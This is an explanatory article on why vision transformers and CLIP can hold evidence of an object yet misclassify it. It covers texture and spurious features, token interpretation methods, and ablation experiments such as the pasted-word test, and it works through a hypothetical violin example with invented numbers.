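# Why a vision model can recognise an object and still misclassify it: texture cues and spurious features

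## What are tokens, texture cues and spurious features?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a name from a list of classes, such as "zebra" or "violin". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on a large set of labelled images. Sometimes a network makes an error because it picks up nothing useful about the object. In other cases, its internal numbers contain good evidence of the object, but a surface pattern or a familiar background influences the answer more. An example of this second kind of error is a classifier labelling a violin "hair slide" (a clip for the hair) because of texture that looks like pencil strokes.

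### From pixels to scores

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images almost unchanged. Its vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. At the common image size of 224 by 224 pixels, patches of 16 by 16 pixels form a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches.

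Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers in total. The network multiplies these numbers by a matrix of weights to produce a vector, called the patch's token. It then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. Without this second vector, the network would receive the patches in no particular order. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed it, accuracy on a test with five labelled images per class fell from 64.2% to 61.4%. They call this gap large, though the network also kept a striking amount of its accuracy without any explicit record of where each patch was.

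The model also uses a class token, which is added to the 196 patch tokens and doesn't correspond to any patch. It starts as a fixed vector learned during training, and the model adds information from the other tokens to it as the computation proceeds.

The gathering happens through attention. In each layer the network computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match, and these matches become weights that add up to 1:

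$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(qk^{\top}/\sqrt{D_h}\right), \qquad \text{output} = Av$$

Here D_h is the length of the query and key vectors. Attention adds a weighted sum of all the values to each token. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel (12 per layer in the smallest of the original models, which has 12 layers), and then a small network processes each token separately. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others attend to nearby patches. The average distance between a token and the patches it attends to grows with depth.

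At the start, a token therefore represents only its own patch. A few layers later, the token that began as a patch of varnished wood also contains information from other parts of the image. However, *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that patch tokens keep spatial information through every layer except the last attention block, so researchers can still sensibly ask what a token at a given place represents.

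At the end the network needs one vector for the whole image. It can take the final state of the class token, or it can average the patch tokens. The two work about equally well once the learning rate suits the choice. A last linear layer then holds one vector of weights per class and computes a score for each, the logit:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot y + b_k$$

where y is the image's vector, w_k the weights for class k and b_k a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "violin" has a logit of 9.0, "hair slide" 9.5, and every other class far less. The probabilities come out at about 38% and 62%, and the answer is "hair slide". The score for "violin" may be very high by any ordinary standard. It only has to be second.

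Convolutional networks, the older design, have no tokens in this sense. Each layer slides small filters across the image and computes a new value at every position from its immediate neighbourhood, so the network takes in larger structures only gradually, over successive layers. Every layer is therefore built around closeness in the image, whereas the attention layers of a vision transformer are global and the network has to learn spatial relations from data. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, point out another difference: a convolution applies the same filter weights to every input, while attention weights depend on the content of the image. When they blanked out half of the patches at random, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, dropped to 0.1%, while a vision transformer of similar size still reached 70%.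 Some of that gap may come from training, since vision transformers of this type usually learn from heavily altered copies of their images. A convolutional network typically ends by averaging over positions, followed by a linear layer and a softmax.

### A list of 1,000 names

The list of classes shapes the errors as much as the network does. The usual list comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs from Flickr and other search engines that human annotators checked. According to the *Dataset Card for ImageNet* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, the standard subset has 1,281,167 training images and 1,000 classes, and the task is to assign each image to one class. The classes are sets of synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. ImageNet's own list, *browse synsets*, includes "violin, fiddle" and "hair slide".

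The classifier's list of 1,000 classes doesn't include "none of these" or "drawing". It therefore gives one of the 1,000 names to a photograph of fog, a pencil sketch, or any object not on the list. The probabilities add up to 1 even for these images. The answer "hair slide" means that this class scored higher than the other 999, but the image may match all 1,000 poorly.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) distinguishes whole-image labels, which record whether a class of object is present, from boxes drawn around the object. A network trained on whole-image labels gets a grid of pixels and a word such as "violin", but nothing that marks which pixels show the violin and which show the carpet.

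### Classifying with words

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, gets its list of classes differently. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's two networks together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training raised the cosine similarity between the vectors of true pairs and lowered it for mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way.

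To classify an image, one writes each class name into a short text such as "A photo of a violin", computes the vectors, and picks the name whose vector is most similar to the image's:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; \cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(x),\, f_{\text{text}}(p_i)\big)$$

where x is the image and p_i the text for class i. This is "zero-shot" classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the dataset at hand. It is less exotic than it looks. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) points out that the text vectors, set side by side as the columns of a matrix, form an ordinary linear classifier. CLIP's similarities therefore work as logits do, after multiplication by a scale factor that training sets. Radford and colleagues capped the factor at 100. At that cap, a lead of just 0.01 in cosine similarity makes one class 2.7 times as probable as its rival.

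CLIP must still choose one label from a list, but the user supplies the list, so the wording of the labels matters, unlike with a fixed linear layer. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and CLIP cannot tell which is meant from the word alone. Putting class names into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5.

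The best version of CLIP ranked the correct ImageNet class first for 76.2% of images and in its top five for 95%. Near misses were therefore common, with the correct class ranked second to fifth for nearly one image in five. Some of those images will contain several objects, so ranking another class first is not always a real mistake.

### Texture and shape, core and spurious

A texture cue is a local surface pattern, such as fur, weave or pencil strokes, that carries information about the class. A small square cut from almost anywhere on the surface contains it. A shape cue lies in the outline of the object and the arrangement of its parts, such as the narrow waist of a violin's body and the long neck above it. Cutting an image into small squares and shuffling them destroys the shape but preserves most of the texture.

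A core feature of a class belongs to the object that the class names, while a spurious feature accompanies the class in the training data but is not part of what makes an object a member of it. In *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) used face photographs labelled as grey-haired or not, a label that correlates with gender in that set. A classifier that relies on signs of gender can score well on most of these faces, but it will do worse on people who do not fit the correlation.

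The distinction between texture and shape is separate from the distinction between spurious and core features, though people often treat texture as spurious and shape as core. A zebra's stripes are a texture, but they are as much a core feature of a zebra as its legs. The grass under an ox is also a texture, but it is spurious because an ox on a beach is still an ox. In the face photographs, the spurious feature is gender, which is not a texture.

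The same pattern can be spurious for one label but not for another. ImageNet's classes include both "wool" and "cardigan", and a woollen surface defines the first but not the second, since a cardigan can be made of cotton. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on what the class name means. The training images alone cannot determine this, because if every ox in them stood on grass, grass would predict the label as well as horns do.

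A core feature can also cause a misclassification. A classifier that labels a striped sofa "zebra" relies on stripes, which zebras really do have, but gives them too much weight relative to the missing legs and head. Evidence that texture caused an error is therefore not enough to show that a spurious feature caused it.

### Three meanings of "recognise"

Saying that a model recognises the object in an image may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

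Saying that a model recognises an object may mean that information about the object can be decoded from the model's internal vectors. The standard test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on those vectors. If the probe can separate violins from other things, the vectors contain something that distinguishes violins. Radford and colleagues compared probes on CLIP's image features with CLIP's own zero-shot answers, which come from comparing those features with the class names. The zero-shot answers were 10 to 25 percentage points less accurate on most datasets and came within three points on only five, so the features held information that the zero-shot method did not use. However, a probe learns from labels like any classifier, so a successful probe for "ox" may have learned to detect grass instead of the animal.

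The claim may instead be that, of all the names in some vocabulary, "violin" is the nearest to a particular token. Chen and colleagues extend CLIP's comparison of images with texts to single tokens, and in a photograph of cars they obtained descriptions such as "Wheels and Tires". This kind of claim is more specific than a probe's result because it ties the object to one token. But every token has a nearest label, even if none is close, and a different vocabulary may give a different one.

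The strongest claim is that the information in a token affects the model's answer. To test this, researchers remove or neutralise the token and check whether the output changes. Chen and colleagues overlaid the word "ocean" on satellite images of forest, and CLIP answered "ocean" for 99% of them. When they zeroed the tokens whose nearest descriptions concerned text, it answered "forest" for 98%. Zeroing random tokens restored "forest" in only 17% of cases, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. The model had evidence of forest all along, but the word outweighed it. A probe that detected forest, or a token whose nearest label was "forest", would have suggested recognition even though the model answered "ocean".

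## How can one tell what a token represents and whether it decided the answer?

A token in a standard vision transformer is a vector of 768 numbers, none of which has a labelled meaning. Researchers have several ways to translate such a vector into words, but they need a separate test to check whether the token affected the answer.

### Sending a token through the network alone

CLIP's training aligned only its final image vector with the vectors of texts. The remaining layers would still have changed a patch token halfway through the network, so a direct comparison with text vectors may mean little. Chen and colleagues, who published their method in 2024 under the title *INViTE*, send the token through the remaining layers on its own. To read a token at layer i, they switch off attention between tokens from that layer onward and keep every step that works on one token at a time:

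$$h'_k = f_V(\mathrm{LN}(h_{k-1})) + h_{k-1}$$

$$h_k = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'_k)) + h'_k$$

Here h is the token, and k runs from i to the last layer. LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and scales the token's numbers to a standard range. The function f_V computes the token's value, and MLP is the small network that processes each token separately. Attention normally gives a token a weighted sum of all tokens' values. Here the token receives only its own value, as if it put all its attention weight on itself, so no other token can add anything from layer i on. The result has the same form as CLIP's final image vector, so one can compare it with the vectors of candidate texts and take the nearest text as the label.

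The method needs no training or labelled images, and its output is easy to follow. In a picture of cows in a field, for example, the network combined tokens that the method interpreted as "black and white", "legs" and "grass". The first two describe the cows, and the third describes what they stand on.

A label that plausibly fits the picture is weak evidence of what a token represents. Chen and colleagues therefore tested their labels on the validation set of VAW, a collection of 3,297 images in which annotators had boxed objects and listed their attributes. For each token whose label named an annotated object or attribute, they masked every instance of that object, read the token again, and recorded how far the original label had moved in the similarity ranking. As a control, they masked random regions with the same total area. Masking the object moved the label's rank 40% to 120% more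 than the random masks did.

The result would mean little without the control, since hiding any large part of an image disturbs the tokens. The controlled test supports the view that the labels depend, on average, on the objects they name, but it doesn't show how many individual labels are right. It also excludes every token whose label matched no annotation, and most of the bad labels are probably among these.

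Another check traced which areas of the image each token had drawn on through the attention layers. A hit meant that more than three-quarters of that area lay inside the boxes around the named object. Hits were much more common than with random masks.

### Comparing a token with the class vectors

A cheaper reading skips the remaining layers altogether. A token has the same length in every layer, so one can multiply any token by the class weights of the last linear layer, which normally meet only the final vector of the image:

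$$p_i^b = E\,x_i^b$$

where x is token i after block b, and E is the matrix whose rows are the class vectors. The output is a full set of logits for that one token. Researchers who study language models call this the logit lens. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied it to seven variants of the vision transformer. Their images came from ImageNet-S, a selection from ImageNet in which annotations mark the pixels that belong to the object.

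They scored each token by the position of the correct class in its ranking:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{|C|}$$

with the rank counted from zero and |C| the number of classes. A token that puts the correct class first scores 1. With 1,000 classes, a token that puts it eleventh still scores 0.99, so averages of this score look flattering. The share of tokens that score exactly 1 is more informative. In the last block it was 60.73% for a transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels and 67.04% for one with patches of 16 by 16, where guessing would give about 0.1%.

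In every variant tested on ImageNet-S, the share of images with at least one token that ranked the correct class first was higher than the share the model classified correctly. Some misclassified images therefore contained such a token. The comparison favours the tokens, since an image has dozens of them and only one has to rank the correct class first, while the model gives only one answer.

In a model that answers from the class token, the patch tokens that leave the last block cannot affect the answer, because no later step uses them. In that block, the class token gathers information from the patches for the last time, using the patch tokens that enter the block. A correct label on a patch token after the last block therefore shows that the network had computed something about the class, but not that it used that information to answer.

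The list of classes also limits this reading. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that visual representations are far more complex than class labels can capture. ImageNet has no class for "curved edge" or "parallel strokes", so a token that represents either will still get the name of some animal or object.

### Splitting a token into features

Both of these readings give a token one best label, although a token usually represents several things at once. A sparse autoencoder separates them. The common TopK version works as follows:

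$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The matrix W_enc takes the token x and computes a strength for each of many thousands of features. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The matrix W_dec rebuilds the token as a weighted sum of k fixed directions, one for each active feature, plus a constant vector b_pre. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt token as close as possible to the original. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) used 30,000 features for CLIP's class token and allowed 64 to be active at a time. In an invented example, a token from a zebra's flank might be rebuilt as 5.1 times a "stripes" feature plus 2.3 times a "short fur" feature, plus about sixty weaker ones.

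The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so people usually look at the images and patches where a feature is strongest and describe what they have in common. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), annotators did this for about 6,600 features, 200 per layer in three models. One feature in the earliest layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the patch grid, not when it falls across several patches. A feature a few layers later responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animals. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated such features as easier to interpret than the network's raw numbers. Features in the middle layers, such as one for the narrow gap between two objects, were the hardest to interpret.

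This approach can find concepts that nobody thought to list in advance. Dreyer and colleagues found features in CLIP for "clipart" and "game rendering", which they could not have named using ImageNet class vectors. But many features are hard to name. Of the 17,455 features that were active often enough to judge, most had top images that didn't look much alike. Strongly active features tended to be clearer, and they also tend to contribute more to the output.

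A name can also be wrong when it is based on too few images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) searched for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, a network that learns from images without any text. They found one that fired on Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps.

Finally, the rebuilt token never exactly matches the original. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variation in the tokens unexplained. That unexplained part could contain evidence that decides a close classification, and no feature would describe it.

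### What a label leaves open

The text nearest to a token may still be a poor match, depending on the vocabulary. For satellite images, Chen and colleagues used 2,088 nouns and adjectives from captions of aerial photographs. In their hair-colour experiment, larger vocabularies generally gave better results. Dreyer and colleagues partly guard against poor matches when naming features by subtracting the similarity to an empty text from the similarity to the label. A negative result means that the label fits worse than no label at all. The same correction could also be applied to single tokens.

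Switching attention off creates a different problem, because the network's later steps were trained on tokens that attention had just updated. Chen and colleagues compared tokens with and without attention and found that both kinds mostly lay in the same regions of the vector space, with a larger gap near the end of the network. To soften the effect, they used a method they call random smoothing, in which they added small random noise to the token, passed it through the layer 100 times and averaged the results.

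Even a correct label may not describe the patch where the token started. When Vilas and colleagues set all attention between patch tokens to zero, the share of last-block tokens for which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance level. Most of the information that makes a token read as "violin" therefore comes from elsewhere in the image.

Some of the class information in a token can come from the background. In the unaltered images, 56.24% of the tokens outside the object ranked the correct class first. After Vilas and colleagues removed all the object's tokens from the input, 38.68% of the background tokens still did. Removing the background instead lowered the rate for object tokens from 71.91% to 44.70%. A token can thus rank "ox" first even when the network received no part of the ox, because such surroundings usually contain one.

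The same mixing affects sparse features. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that the patch where a feature fires is often not the patch that makes it fire. They traced each activation back to the parts of the image that drive it. One feature in CLIP seemed to represent an open mouth, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" describes it better. Inserting the patches found by tracing into an image restored a feature more effectively than inserting the patches where it had been strongest.

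When two properties always occur together, the images alone can't show which one the feature represents. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) proposes shifting the patch tokens along the feature's direction, using a decoder to turn the altered tokens back into an image, and looking at what has changed.

The information a token contains can also differ from the information the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers that count objects. They trained linear probes to read the count from tokens at different depths. They also used activation patching, copying tokens from the run on one image into the run on an altered version of it, to see whether the output changed accordingly. Object tokens in the middle layers strongly affected the output count, although the probes could read the count from them only weakly. The probes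 read the count accurately from object tokens in the final layer, but patching those tokens had no effect on the output.

A probe can miss information that the network uses or detect information that the network doesn't use. Vilas and colleagues saw the latter when they probed for image classes. They trained a probe for every token position and layer, then removed tokens in the order of the probes' scores and measured the model's accuracy. In some layers the probes identified classes more accurately than the logit lens did, but their scores did not significantly predict which tokens the model needed.

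*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text. The researchers looked for directions in its internal vectors that distinguish two kinds of text task. Random directions did so with an average accuracy of 82.5%. The direction with the strongest effect under intervention distinguished the tasks with only 54.0% accuracy, yet none of 100 random directions matched its effect. These were text tasks, so the parallel with image classifiers is loose.

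### The pasted word, step by step

After interpreting a token, one can test whether it affected the answer by removing it. Chen and colleagues did this in an experiment where CLIP called forests "ocean". They pasted white boxes with the black word "ocean" onto 100 satellite images of forest and let CLIP choose among five labels (ocean, forest, runway, parking and residential). Then they found the text nearest to each token in every layer and selected the tokens whose nearest text was on a short list, which included "word", "black letters" and "a line of text on a white background". The word "ocean" was not on the list, so the selection didn't depend on knowing what the box said. They set the selected tokens to zero or, as a control, the same number of random ones.

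| Treatment | Clean image, answer "forest" | Clean image, answer "ocean" | Pasted word, answer "forest" | Pasted word, answer "ocean" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 5% | 1% | 99% |
| Random tokens zeroed | 97% | 3% | 17% | 82% |
| Tokens read as text zeroed | 97% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

The intervention was small. With random smoothing, which gave the same percentages, it removed an average of 0.533 out of 50 tokens per layer, or about 6.4 per image over twelve layers. The clean images are a useful second control, because a crude intervention could have pushed every image towards "forest" or damaged answers that were already right. On these images, zeroing the text tokens did not increase "forest" answers any more than zeroing random tokens did.

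In one example, tokens that attended to the pasted word read as "lake-blue". The word had already turned into something like the colour of water before it reached the class token. "Lake-blue" was not on the list for removal, but zeroing the tokens that read as text seems to have been enough to block their downstream effects.

Two features of the design make the result look a little stronger than it is. First, there are only five labels, so few alternatives to "forest" remain once the support for "ocean" is removed. Second, the random control uses tokens from anywhere in the image, while many of the selected tokens presumably came from patches under the white box. Zeroing the tokens under the box without interpreting them might have worked just as well.

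A second version of the test partly addresses the first worry. Chen and colleagues took 500 ImageNet photographs from ten categories and pasted the name of a wrong category onto each. Accuracy was 54.0% with the pasted word and 51.8% after they zeroed random tokens, so random removal didn't help here. Zeroing the tokens identified as text raised it to 88.8%. On the clean photographs, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

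They also replaced tokens, which is a harder test of a label than removing them. In satellite images that CLIP classified as "highway", they swapped the tokens labelled as cars for tokens labelled as aircraft, taken from images of airports. CLIP then answered "airport" for 73% of the images, or 95% with random smoothing. When they replaced the same number of random tokens, it answered "airport" for 18%. The labels evidently captured something that CLIP uses. But random smoothing changed only how they read the tokens, so the rise from 73% to 95% shows how much the selection of tokens can depend on technical details.

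### How to remove something, and what removal can miss

Replacing a token with a zero vector is convenient, but such a vector may never occur in the network's normal use. Layer normalisation and the constant terms in later steps also turn it into a fixed signal, so zeroing a token doesn't fully remove it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead sets an ablated feature to its median strength across the dataset. Activation patching uses a more realistic replacement, a state that the network produced for another image.

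Replacing a token with the version rebuilt from its sparse features changes the chosen feature but also loses everything the autoencoder failed to capture. Stevens and colleagues therefore first compute the error x − x̂ between the original token and its rebuilt version, then change the feature, rebuild the token and add the same error back. When they lowered a feature for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay, the model's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

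Testing thousands of features one by one takes a long time, so researchers often estimate their effects. The logit lens is a tempting shortcut for this: if a feature's direction resembles the vector of a class, it ought to support that class. Dreyer and colleagues worked out why this can fail. They define the effect of feature j as the drop in CLIP's similarity y between image and text when the feature's strength a_j goes to zero, and they approximate it by strength times slope:

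$$R_j = y - y\,\big|_{a_j=0} \;\approx\; a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

At the end of the network, if one neglects a bias term, the slope is proportional to

$$\cos(v_j, t) - y\,\cos(v_j, x)$$

where v_j is the feature's direction, t the text's vector and x the image's vector. The first term is the logit-lens score. The second term is there because a cosine ignores length. A feature that points the same way as the image's vector makes that vector longer without turning it towards the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit-lens score is 0.20, the similarity y is 0.30, and the feature's similarity to the image is 0.8. The result is 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04. The feature resembles the text, and yet removing it would bring the image closer to the text.

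Dreyer and colleagues tested the formula on ImageNet images from 100 classes, with 50 images per class. When they switched off features in order of estimated effect, the similarity fell faster than when they used the order of the logit-lens scores or a random order. When they started with all features off and switched them on, the order of estimated effect also restored the similarity fastest.

Vilas and colleagues made a similar estimate for patch tokens by computing how much closer the class token would come to a given class if it attended more to a given patch. The class can be the right one or a wrong one, such as "ibex" for a photograph of an impala that the model called an ibex. In a transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, they could remove up to 60% of the tokens that ranked lowest by this measure without reducing the model's accuracy, so a token can have an accurate label even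 if the model doesn't need it to classify the image.

However, a model can normally use a component and still give the same answer without it. Takatsuki and colleagues ablated attention heads in a large CLIP model. Heads whose output resembled the input image generally mattered more, but removing some of them changed little. They suspect self-repair, an effect first described in language models, where later parts of a network make up for a missing one. So an ablation that changes nothing is weaker evidence than one that changes the answer.

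Looking only at the final answer also hides effects of an ablation. If "hair slide" leads "violin" by 0.5 logits and an ablation cuts the lead to 0.1, the answer stays the same even though the lead has shrunk by four-fifths. Researchers should report the change in logits as well as whether the answer changed.

### Testing the claim that texture caused an error

A token that reads as "pencil strokes" fits the claim that texture made a classifier call a violin "hair slide", but such tokens probably also appear in pencil drawings that the classifier gets right. The claim needs several kinds of test, because each can miss something that another would detect.

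One test is ablation with a random control. The researcher neutralises the tokens or features that represent the strokes and checks whether the lead of "hair slide" over "violin" shrinks. The researcher then repeats this with an equal number of random tokens, ideally ones with similar strength and position. A single random draw isn't enough. Takatsuki and colleagues, who pasted a flower onto photographs and ablated the heads that seemed to represent it, repeated their random selection 50 times. Random selections can also do surprisingly well. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* scores sets of features by how well they reproduce a class score, and reports 30.2% for random features in an ordinary vision transformer, compared with 94.1% for carefully chosen ones.

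Ablation still relies on the researcher's interpretation of the tokens. If the "pencil strokes" tokens also contain part of the outline, removing them tests both at once. The researcher can avoid this by changing the image itself, replacing the strokes with another surface while keeping the outline and the arrangement of the parts. If the model now classifies the image as a violin, the original texture contributed to the error. Restyling can also alter contrast or blur thin lines, so it is wise to try several new textures and check that the outline is intact.

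Dreyer and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a classifier they had trained on CLIP's image vectors to separate melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin lesions. One influential feature represented a red hue in the background. When they changed the red colouring of the test images, accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Damage to the images would probably have lowered both figures, whereas changing a cue for "not melanoma" should move them in opposite directions, as happened here.

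One can also show the texture without the object, for example by filling a blank square or an unrelated outline with the same strokes. If the classifier still answers "hair slide", the texture is sufficient for that answer. But a classifier has to choose some class even for a blank square, so one should compare the "hair slide" logit with its value when other textures fill the same shape. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the same idea for objects that accompany a class, such as graffiti on freight cars. It measures how well a classifier's score separates images of the class from images that show only the accompanying feature. Across seven such classes, this separation was 0.854 for an unedited transformer, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When an image of the class was paired with one showing only the accompanying feature, the second therefore scored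 higher about one time in seven. Suppressing the accompanying features reduced these errors, which shows that the features contributed to them.

Finally, the tests have to cover many images. In the forest experiment, zeroing random tokens removed the error in about one in six images, so a test on a single image could have been misleading. The images should include drawings that the classifier gets right as well as those it gets wrong. If removing the strokes lowers the logit for "hair slide" equally in both groups, texture pushes the classifier towards that class, but something else must explain why it misclassifies only some of the drawings.

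## How can a model register a violin and answer "hair slide"?

The violin labelled "hair slide" is a hypothetical example. It isn't drawn from a particular model or dataset, and all the numbers given for it here are invented. It is still useful because the usual explanation combines four claims, any of which could be false: some tokens contain evidence of a violin, many more contain evidence of fine strokes, strokes raise the score for "hair slide", and that score ends up higher than the one for "violin".

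### A sum over 196 patches

The arithmetic is simplest in a model that averages its patch tokens and passes the average to the last linear layer. Both steps are linear, so the score for a class splits into one contribution per patch:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} x_i + b_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} w_k \cdot x_i + b_k$$

Suppose that in a pencil drawing the violin fills 30 patches and shading fills the other 166. Each violin patch adds 8 to the sum for "violin", and each shading patch adds 2 to the sum for "hair slide". All other contributions, including the constants, are zero.

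$$s_{\text{violin}} = \frac{30 \times 8}{196} = 1.22, \qquad s_{\text{hair slide}} = \frac{166 \times 2}{196} = 1.69$$

Between these two classes, the model gives "hair slide" a probability of 61.5%. A violin patch supports "violin" four times as strongly as a stroke patch supports "hair slide", but there are more than five times as many stroke patches. Comparing each token with the class vectors separately would correctly rank "violin" first for 30 of them, by a wide margin.

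Halving the stroke evidence, so that each stroke patch adds 1, lowers the "hair slide" logit to 0.85, and "violin" wins with 59%, although the violin itself is unchanged. Cropping the drawing more tightly can have the same effect. If the violin then fills 40 patches, the logits are 1.63 for "violin" and 1.59 for "hair slide". The same drawing can therefore get either answer, depending on how much of the shading is in view.

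The example also shows why a small ablation can miss a texture. Strokes can cover the whole sheet, whereas a word pasted into one corner of an image covers only a few patches. Each stroke patch contributes only 0.01 to a lead of 0.47, so removing any single one would not change the answer, and it takes 47 of them to make "violin" win. Zeroing 47 patches at random would still leave "hair slide" ahead by about 0.36 on average, because some of those patches would be part of the violin.

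The 61.5% comes from comparing only two classes. If the other 998 ImageNet classes all had a logit of 0, "hair slide" would get about 0.5% and "violin" about 0.3%. The model would still answer "hair slide", but every class would have a very low probability. That would suggest that the drawing is unlike anything in the training data, more than that its strokes strongly favour "hair slide", so the other logits are also useful for investigating such an error.

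### When attention sets the weights

A model that answers from a class token replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Let A be the share of attention that goes to the violin patches. If the contributions are otherwise the same, the logits become

$$s_{\text{violin}} = 8A, \qquad s_{\text{hair slide}} = 2(1 - A)$$

and "violin" wins whenever A is above 20%. Averaging fixes A at 30/196, or 15.3%. Attention can move it in either direction:

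| Weight of a violin patch compared with a stroke patch | Attention on the violin | "Violin" logit | "Hair slide" logit | Answer (probability between the two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8.3% | 0.66 | 1.83 | "hair slide" (76.3%) |
| Equal | 15.3% | 1.22 | 1.69 | "hair slide" (61.5%) |
| Double | 26.5% | 2.12 | 1.47 | "violin" (65.8%) |

The patch tokens are identical in all three rows, so even someone who read them perfectly could not predict the answer without the attention weights. These weights come from a softmax and are sensitive to the match between the class token's query and the patches' keys. Raising that match by about 0.33 for the violin patches is enough to change the answer.

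A real class token gathers information in every layer, and the small networks between the attention steps are nonlinear, so the contributions no longer add up exactly. The order in which features appear may also matter. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces how a vision transformer classifies a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. Features for green colour dominate layers 0 to 5. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6, one for round fruits in layer 8, and one specific to Granny Smiths only in layer 9.

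If the model processes a violin drawing the same way, evidence of strokes is available from the start, but evidence of a violin appears only near the end. The class token would then have many more opportunities to collect evidence of strokes. This is plausible, but the apple analysis can't confirm it because it averages each feature over all tokens, so it doesn't show what the class token took from which patch.

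The late evidence does at least seem to stay in place long enough to be useful. Given what *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* found about spatial information, the class token can probably still pick out the violin's patches when it gathers from them for the last time.

An experiment by Naseer and colleagues comes close to combining two rows of the table in one network. They added a second summary token, called a shape token, next to the class token and trained it to focus on shape through distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. On the same image, one summary token could show a high shape bias and the other a high texture bias. Patch tokens can therefore support a shape-based and a texture-based answer at once. But training the shape token presumably changed the patch tokens as well, so we can't infer from the experiment how much unused shape information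 an ordinary classifier has.

### Why "hair slide" and not something else?

The example assumes that strokes count towards "hair slide". One possible reason is that photographs of hair slides usually show hair, whose strands form fine parallel lines that pencil shading can resemble. If most training photographs of the class contain such lines, training could build them into the class vector. This is a hypothesis, and each step needs evidence.

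Other classes show that a model can classify an object partly by things that often appear with it. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the feature for "freight car" near the end of the network is built from three earlier features, for containers, wheels and graffiti. The researchers ablated the graffiti feature and one such feature for each of six other classes, such as eucalyptus for "koala" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". The score for telling images of the class from images showing only the accompanying item rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

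They had picked each feature by analysing a single image, yet removing it helped across the class. An accompanying object can therefore contribute regularly to a class score, as the hair hypothesis requires. This is only a parallel, though, because "hair slide" was not among the seven classes.

The hypothesis also depends on the network treating pencil strokes like hair, and the early layers provide some suggestive evidence for this. In the same work, the lettering on a street sign first activates a feature for stripes, then one for diagonal lines, then one for curves. Features for written characters appear only from layer 3. In a photograph of a tabby cat, features for fur and whiskers appear in the early layers, long before the feature for a cat's face. The early layers seem to represent fine lines generically, and later layers identify what the lines belong to. Hair, pencil strokes and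 violin strings could therefore share features until the network combines them with their surroundings, which in a pencil drawing are also made of pencil lines. However, each of these analyses covers only one image, and none compares hair with pencil.

A violin's strings are also fine parallel lines, so some strokes may add to the "violin" score as well. Salient ImageNet is a catalogue in which annotators judged whether the visual features behind a class fall on the main object or on something else. For one feature of the violin class, all five annotators chose the main object, and two of them named the fingerboard. Their judgements don't distinguish the shape of the fingerboard from the strings that run along it. If the strings matter, fine parallel lines are partly a core feature of violins.

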